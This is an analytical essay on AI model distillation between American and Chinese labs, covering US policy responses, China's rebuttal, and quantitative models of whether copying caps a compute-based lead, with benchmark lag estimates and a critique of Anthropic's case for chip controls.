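Privacy law is a separate obstacle to companies sharing information about attacks. The Stored Communications Act has an exception for disclosures that protect the provider's own rights or property, but it isn't obvious that Anthropic is protecting its own property when it warns Google about an attack on Gemini. CNAS wants official guidance that companies may exchange account details, network origins and hashed prompts. H.R. 8283 would allow companies to report attacks to the Commerce Department in confidence.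 IAPS criticises the bill for not solving the antitrust and privacy problems that arise when companies share information with each other.

### China's reply

China's Ministry of Commerce has rejected the US accusations. Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (May 2026) makes the Chinese case in more detail.

It accuses the United States of a double standard. Researchers at Stanford and Berkeley trained the early open models Alpaca and Vicuna on text from OpenAI's models, and Cursor built Composer 2 on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The comparison with Cursor is weak, because Moonshot had published K2.5's weights and approved the arrangement. Alpaca and Vicuna are better examples, since foreign researchers who did the same today could meet the bill's definition of an attack. They undercut the claim that all distillation is theft,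 but because both projects were small and open about their methods, they do little to answer the charge that Chinese labs used thousands of fake accounts.

Fudan University also argues that the accusations serve American competition policy. US companies spend billions of dollars on training and earn less from it if a rival can get similar abilities cheaply, so they have asked the government for protection. The university attributes Chinese progress to better data, algorithms and architectures, such as DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention, which nobody can copy from a chatbot's answers.

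Yet it also predicts that US measures could suddenly raise costs late in training and cause a shortage of high-quality synthetic data. This would happen only if Chinese developers were getting a significant amount of that data from American models. The prediction is hard to reconcile with dismissing the issue as political, but it fits the view that distillation is a useful supplement.

The two governments discussed distillation in Chengdu in July 2026. AsiaOne reports that US Commerce Department officials warned Chinese regulators that collecting American models' outputs could sometimes amount to intellectual property theft. According to a US official, the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting in cases of theft, but made no concrete commitments. China could make that offer without giving up much, because no court has settled when distillation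 counts as theft.

China could also retaliate by restricting overseas access to its most advanced models. The House committees say Beijing has reportedly considered this, although they describe it as a way to profit from foreign dependence rather than a response to the distillation charges. Such a restriction would hurt American companies that build products on Kimi or Qwen, while OpenAI and Anthropic would probably gain customers.

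## Whether copying caps a lead built on computing power

The US government has been more willing to limit China's chips than to punish distillation. Chip limits widen the compute gap, but whether a wider gap produces a longer lead depends on how copying works. If copying only lets a follower get more out of each chip, the leader can offset this by adding chips of its own. But if copying lets a follower match whatever the leader releases within a few months, however few chips it has, extra compute would not lengthen the lead.

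### A multiplier or a fixed delay

A simple model of either possibility needs to count better algorithms as well as more chips, so it uses effective compute, which is compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If a lab doubles its compute and finds a method that needs half as many operations, its effective compute quadruples. Let $g$ be the factor by which the leader's effective compute grows each year, and $R$ the compute gap.

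In the multiplier model, leaks of all kinds make the follower's compute go $m$ times as far. The follower then has $m/R$ times the leader's effective compute, and the lead is the number of years, $t$, since the leader was at that level. The leader has grown by a factor of $g^t$ in the meantime, so $g^t = R/m$ and

$$t = \frac{\ln(R/m)}{\ln g}.$$

For illustration, suppose $R = 10$ and $g = 12$. Without copying, $m$ is 1 and the lead is about 11 months. If copying makes the follower's compute go three times as far ($m = 3$), the lead falls to about 6 months. If the compute gap then rises to 30, the lead returns to about 11 months.

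The lead in time grows with the logarithm of the compute gap, so every doubling of the gap adds 3.3 months. A tenfold advantage is therefore less decisive than it sounds, because at this rate of growth the leader had only a tenth of its present effective compute 11 months ago.

The multiplier model assumes that effective compute alone determines capability and grows equally fast on both sides. It also assumes that, without leaks, Chinese and American labs would get the same results from the same chips, and that $m$ doesn't depend on the size of the compute gap.

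In the fixed-delay model, the follower matches every released model after the same delay, say six months. The lead over released models is then six months whether the compute gap is tenfold or thirtyfold. If the gap were below about 3.5-fold, the follower would match each release sooner without copying. The fixed-delay model assumes that a released model reveals enough for a follower to reproduce its abilities, and that the follower always has enough compute to do so.

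The delay can stay at six months as the compute gap widens only if copying makes the follower's compute go proportionally further. That compute must go 2.9 times as far at a tenfold gap, 8.7 times as far at a 30-fold gap, and 29 times as far at a 100-fold gap. The distillation experiments with R1 and other models suggest a severalfold saving for broad capability. The delay could therefore stay at six months with roughly today's compute gap, but it would be surprising if it did so with a 100-fold gap.

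Checking whether the capability gap grows with the compute gap would distinguish the models. An increase in the compute gap from 10x to 30x should add about five months to the lead in the multiplier model and nothing in the fixed-delay model. A change from 9x to 11x would be too small to use, because it would add only one month in the multiplier model, which is less than the usual difference between two ways of measuring the lead.

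### Current estimates

Published estimates of the US lead over China in computing power are fairly close. Parrack estimates nine to one, and Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, estimates roughly seven to one. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites a study's projection of about 11 to one if the United States tightens its restrictions.

Nobody knows exactly how many chips China has. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has the equivalent of 2.8 million Nvidia H100 chips, about an eighth of the world's total, with a 90% range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. In the multiplier model, going from one end of that range to the other changes the lead by almost five months.

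The national ratio also understates the gap in computing power between a single Chinese lab and its US rivals. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI has the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, 60% of ChinaTalk's figure for all of China. Chinese labs share the national total with one another and with every other user of AI chips. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI spent about 23 times as much on compute for research and development in 2024 as Zhipu did in the year to June 2025.

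Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that global AI computing capacity doubles every seven months, which means it grows 3.3-fold a year. For $g$ to be 12, algorithmic efficiency would also have to improve 3.7-fold a year, a rate that is plausible but assumed. If algorithms were improving tenfold a year, $g$ would be 33.

The table puts these values into the multiplier model.

| Compute gap | Lead without copying ($g = 12$) | Lead if $m = 3$ ($g = 12$) | Lead if $m = 3$ ($g = 33$) |
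|---|---|---|---|
| 7 (Wang) | 9.4 months | 4.1 months | 2.9 months |
| 9 (Parrack) | 10.6 months | 5.3 months | 3.8 months |
| 11 (study cited by Anthropic) | 11.6 months | 6.3 months | 4.5 months |
| 23 (OpenAI and Zhipu) | 15.1 months | 9.8 months | 7.0 months |

Even without any copying, a seven- to elevenfold American advantage in computing power would give a lead of at most a year. Faster growth shortens that lead, measured in months, because the follower closes the same gap sooner.

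### Epoch AI's argument that copying is not enough

In April 2026, Epoch AI argued that a lab with a tenth of the leader's compute can make up part of the difference, but probably not all. It considered three strategies: inventing better methods faster than the leader, copying the leader's methods, and using the leader's models. Only invention could take the lab past the leader, since copying mainly helps it catch up.

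Epoch AI sees some reasons why labs with little compute might invent more. They have to be efficient, and they can try risky designs because they lose less when a training run fails. But testing new methods takes compute, and richer labs can run more tests and pay researchers more. Epoch AI also notes that labs with plenty of compute came up with modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models. It concedes that these ideas may not have needed much compute, which weakens this evidence.

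Kimi K3 is a useful test of this step. Moonshot says it is about 2.5 times as efficient as Kimi K2, which came out a year earlier, and a growth rate of $g = 12$ already includes a 3.7-fold improvement in algorithms each year. If that 3.7-fold figure is about right, Moonshot was roughly keeping up with the field, as Epoch AI would expect.

Epoch AI's main objection on copying methods is that knowledge flows in both directions. Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent American developers now build products on Chinese open models. But the best-documented borrowers, such as Cursor and Harvey, are not the companies whose lead is in question. OpenAI and Anthropic probably already know much of what DeepSeek publishes. A follower has more to learn from a leader than the reverse, although American secrecy limits what Chinese labs can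 learn. Epoch AI's view that the two flows roughly cancel out is reasonable, but nobody has measured them.

Epoch AI thinks training on a stronger model's outputs is the most promising option for a lab short of compute. It guesses that this shrinks a tenfold compute gap by a factor of several, but doesn't close it. That may slightly understate the benefit, because the guess mainly covers training on generated text, and Anthropic has since alleged that Chinese labs also used Claude to write practice environments and help with engineering.

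The savings from the three approaches multiply, but Epoch AI doesn't estimate their combined effect. If invention and copied methods each made a follower 1.5 times as efficient relative to the leader, and distillation made it four times as efficient, the total gain would be $1.5 \times 1.5 \times 4 = 9$. That would be enough to cancel the national compute gap, though no single gain would come close. Epoch AI doesn't reach this result because it thinks the first two approaches help the leader at least about as much as the follower. Its conclusion therefore depends heavily on its judgments about those two approaches, which have the least evidence behind them.

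### The record of the capability gap

Epoch AI found in January 2026 that every model at the frontier since 2023 had been American. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average over that period, with a range of four to 14 months. Before Kimi K3, US policymakers took comfort in estimates of a lead of six to 12 months, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026).

Estimates of how far K3 lags American models depend heavily on the test. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), by a pseudonymous analyst, compares two broad indexes. Epoch AI's capability index estimates how hard each benchmark is and scores models accordingly. Artificial Analysis's index gives more weight to agentic work and short coding problems. The analyst measures the lag either from the American models that scored just above and below K3 or from trend lines fitted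 to many models.

| Chinese model | Measure | Lag behind US models |
|---|---|---|
| All since 2023 | Epoch AI's index | 7 months on average |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Epoch AI's index, nearest models (scaling01) | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Epoch AI's index, trend lines (scaling01) | 6.1 months |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Artificial Analysis index, nearest models (scaling01) | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
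| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Artificial Analysis index, trend lines (scaling01) | 2.9 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, 4 November 2026 | Artificial Analysis progress index (Raschka) | 64 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, 3 December 2026 | Artificial Analysis progress index (Raschka) | 93 days |

Raschka measures the lag as the time since a closed model first reached the Chinese model's score, so it grows by a day every day until a better open model comes out. In the last two rows, K3.1 Pro went from 64 to 93 days behind without either side getting better or worse. Changes of about a month in such figures may therefore reflect only release dates.

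Running the multiplier model backwards gives the $m$ needed to produce a given lag. With a compute gap of 9 and $g = 12$, a lag of three months implies that Chinese labs get 4.8 times as much from their compute as American labs do. A lag of seven months implies 2.1 times as much, and nine months 1.4 times. The 14-month maximum implies that Chinese labs got only about half as much from their compute as American labs did at the time. Most of these values fit Epoch AI's guess of a severalfold saving.

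They don't confirm it, though, because this $m$ includes everything that shortens the measured lag. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part and a part from the United States. The American part includes smuggled chips, distillation, purchased reinforcement learning environments, espionage, returning researchers and help from American models. An index score is a single number, so it can't show how much each contributed.

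Smuggled chips alone could make a large difference to the compute gap. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate of smuggled compute equivalent to 660,000 H100s through 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is roughly a third of China's total compute. If Parrack's ninefold figure includes these chips, the gap would be about 13.5-fold without them, and the lead would be two months longer.

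Chinese innovation would shorten the lag too. *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026) reports a Moonshot representative as saying that K3's improvement came mainly from original work on its architecture, not from distilling existing models. If Moonshot's designs are better than the American ones, they would explain part of a short lag. Outsiders can study Moonshot's designs but can't compare them with the American ones, which are unpublished.

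Labs can also shorten the measured lag by tuning their models to well-known benchmarks. *How far behind are open models?* compares open and closed models on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks, but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. According to Epoch AI, open models also trailed by about seven months on a test of assembling IKEA furniture from photographs, compared with an average of four months for general capability.

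K3.1 Pro's scores changed in the same direction when Artificial Analysis revised its index. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported that the model scored 55 in October, three points below Claude Opus 5.5. Artificial Analysis then added harder reasoning problems, real software engineering, scientific tasks and more private test sets. On the new version, K3.1 Pro scores 47 and Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65, according to *美国大模型为何再度领先？* (祁, 2026). Some of the wider gap comes from Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released after the first comparison, and points on the two versions aren't equivalent. But K3.1 Pro also fell from fourth place to twelfth.

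Suppose benchmark tuning hides four months of the true lag, which is about how much the lag differs between public and private tests. The true lag would then be about seven months instead of Raschka's 93 days, and the implied $m$ would fall from 4.8 to 2.1. More than half of the apparent benefit from copying would disappear, even though the labs had copied just as much.

The record also doesn't settle which model of copying is right, because it isn't clear that the compute gap has changed much. Epoch AI weakly guesses that it has not, and thinks this is why the capability gap has not changed much either. Both models predict a steady lead in that case. According to 4o4-ai's summary of his predictions, however, Lambert finds it surprising that closed models did not pull further ahead, given how much more compute their developers had for training and research. If the compute gap did grow in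 2025 and 2026, his observation is evidence for a cap.

The compute gap may be about to grow. Anthropic cites an analysis that expects Huawei to produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and only 2% in 2027. The effect of a larger gap will be hard to isolate, because the US government and American labs moved in November to block smuggled chips, rented overseas chips and distillation all at once, as Parekh (2026) describes in *China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*. In the multiplier model, the lead would grow because $R$ had risen, but in either model it would grow because copying had become harder. Parekh already puts the lead at nine months, up from three to six, and Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, gives nine months as an upper limit, but neither figure can show which model is right.

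### How a leader could escape the cap

Reinforcement learning works against a fixed delay because the student has to make its own attempts. Suppose copying makes a share $p$ of the training work $k$ times cheaper and leaves the rest as expensive as before. The overall saving is then

$$m = \frac{1}{(1 - p) + p/k}.$$

If copying cuts the compute needed for 90% of the work by a factor of ten, the follower can do 5.3 times as much with the same compute. If it does so for only half of the work, $m$ falls to 1.8, and it could not exceed 2 even if the copied half took no compute. With a ninefold compute gap and $g = 12$, that drop alone would lengthen the lead from 2.6 months to 7.7. So the more compute labs devote to reinforcement learning, the less a follower can save by copying.

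Leaders may also be able to train on data that followers can't get by copying. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Lambert suggests that closed labs could use reinforcement learning directly on feedback from their users. A company with many paying customers sees which of its model's attempts they accept, correct or abandon. A follower that buys the model's answers doesn't get that information. To gather its own, it needs customers and the chips to serve them.

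Copying also can't remove the US advantage in capacity to serve users. Even if a Chinese lab perfectly copied the best American model, US companies with nine times as many chips could run about nine times as many copies, so they would still lead in total output. Parrack argues that as AI improves, compute increasingly amounts to manpower, because it determines how many AI workers a country can use in its economy or military. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 adds that K3 reasons less efficiently than American models, which would make the real difference in output larger.

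Unreleased models could have the largest effect on the lead. A follower can't collect outputs from a model that only its developer uses, so the full lead is the time the developer keeps the model to itself plus the follower's delay after release. scaling01 reports that Anthropic's employees had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, 105 days before the public could buy a comparable model. If followers needed 64 to 95 days after release, as Raschka found for K3.1 Pro and K3, the full lead would be about six months.

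How the developer uses those months matters more than how many it has. Anthropic argues that more compute lets a lab run more experiments and find more algorithmic improvements, and that this work will speed up as AI models do more of the research. Epoch AI raised the same possibility in April. It described the gains so far as perhaps noticeable but not game-changing, and expected them to grow within a few years. 祁 thinks the speed-up has already begun and may explain why American models pulled ahead in late 2026. The rankings he cites are consistent with that, but the revised index and a run of American releases explain them at least as well.

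In a rough calculation, faster research widens the leader's advantage in effective compute much more than its lead in time. A ninefold compute gap, with $g = 12$ and $m = 3$, gives a lead of 5.3 months. Suppose unreleased models then let the leader make two years' worth of algorithmic progress in one, while the follower continues at the old pace. After a year, the leader has gained a further 3.7-fold advantage. After allowing for copying, its lead in effective compute has grown from 3-fold to 11-fold, but its lead in time has grown only from 5.3 months to 7.6, because the leader now needs less time to make the same amount of progress.

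Months are therefore a poor measure of the lead when progress is speeding up. In the fixed-delay model too, a constant six-month lead would mean a larger capability gap each year. If progress were fast enough, six months could separate an AI that helps researchers from one that replaces them.

Followers would also get some of the research speedup, because they can use released American models as research assistants, as Alibaba allegedly did with Claude. They can also use their own models. According to scaling01, K3 matches Fable 5 at writing the low-level code that makes AI chips run efficiently, which speeds up experiments. But a lab can run only as many assistants as it has chips for, so the leader, with more chips, should still benefit more.

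### What keeps followers close

The work American labs most want to sell is also some of the easiest to learn from. Customers increasingly pay for agents that work for hours, and they can see an agent's actions even when the lab hides its reasoning. As the tasks get longer, buyers get a longer worked example from each sale. This could keep $m$ from falling even as reinforcement learning becomes more important.

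Second-hand distillation through open weights could also keep followers close, because a US company could prevent it only by keeping out every capable lab. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts "dozens" of labs in China against three American champions.

Having many labs also improves China's odds. The capability gap is measured between the American frontier and the best Chinese model at the time, so if ten labs make different bets on architecture or data, only one has to succeed. If that lab publishes, the others can copy it. But the ten labs split a limited supply of chips. This matters more as the largest training runs grow, because ten clusters that are each too small can't do what one large cluster can.

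### Does distillation strengthen the case for chip controls?

Anthropic published *2028* in May to argue for tighter controls on chips and on access to American models. It describes two possible futures. In one, the US government closes the loopholes that let Chinese labs get smuggled and overseas chips, and it disrupts distillation. In that future, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028, and the lead is growing. In the other, the government does not act, and American chips and models help Chinese labs stay only a few months behind.

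Anthropic thinks chip controls and measures against distillation reinforce each other. It argues that a Chinese lab needs a minimum amount of compute to distill effectively, so limiting its access to chips could also "materially impair" distillation. On this view, evidence of distillation is a reason for stricter chip controls. Anthropic has a commercial interest in both policies, since they would weaken its competitors.

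Whether the argument works depends on how $m$ changes with the compute gap. In the multiplier model, $m$ stays constant, so the effects of chips and copying add up. Doubling the compute gap lengthens the lead by 3.3 months whether or not anyone distills. Distillation shortens the lead but does not change how effective chip controls are. In the fixed-delay model, distillation undermines the case for chip controls, because a wider compute gap does not lengthen the lead over released models until somebody blocks the copying. Anthropic is right only if copying becomes less valuable as the follower's compute shrinks.

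The ChatGPT imitations of 2023 showed that a lab needs a strong base model to benefit much from a teacher model, and both pre-training and large-scale reinforcement learning take a lot of compute. Fine-tuning on the teacher's outputs, however, takes too little compute for chip limits to prevent. Chip controls are therefore likely to reduce what Chinese labs gain from distillation without stopping it.

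Anthropic's forecast of a 12- to 24-month lead is harder to justify. With $g = 12$, a 12-month lead requires the leader to have 12 times the follower's effective compute after copying, and a 24-month lead requires 144 times. The 11-to-one compute gap that Anthropic cites would give a lead of 11.6 months if distillation and every other leak stopped. To reach 24 months, American labs would also need algorithms about 13 times as efficient as China's. This is possible, since Anthropic expects compute to lead to better algorithms, but the upper half of its range depends on faster AI research as well as enforcement.

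佘 takes nearly the opposite view. He notes that Chinese labs released no flagship models for more than two months after K3, just as Anthropic was strengthening its defences, and that some people took this as proof that the labs could not advance without distillation. K3.1 Pro then came out and cut the gap between the best open and closed models from 12 points to 3 on the Artificial Analysis index of the time. 佘 considers this a direct counterexample to the idea that Chinese models depend entirely on distillation.

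It does count against the extreme version of that idea, but it is not conclusive. Anthropic attributes more than 23 million exchanges with Claude between May and July to Moonshot, which could have used them in a model it released in October. Nobody has shown that the stronger defences had stopped Moonshot from collecting more by then. The lull is equally weak evidence for the other side, because labs often go a few months without a flagship release.

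Trends don't show that followers will catch up regardless, either. When scaling01 extended the trend in Artificial Analysis scores up to K3, Chinese models overtook American ones in late 2027, but on Epoch AI's index the trend lines never crossed. scaling01 also forecast that Chinese models would reach Mythos Preview's level 6.6 to 12.5 months after its announcement. They may have reached it slightly sooner. K3.1 Pro came out six and a half months after the announcement, and Raschka's figures put it above Fable 5, which scaling01 rates about equal to Mythos Preview. But those figures use a different index, and Fable 5 had been on general sale for most of the time since June.

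A capable follower will probably reach any given level eventually, whatever the leader does, but it is harder to tell whether it could go further by itself. tilmanr and Schaeffer think people should ask what would happen to the gap if American labs slowed down, for instance to work on safety. If Chinese labs depend mainly on American outputs, they would close in on the last released model and then slow down as well. If their progress is mostly their own, they would pass that model after a few months. The lag in December 2026 could be the same in either case.
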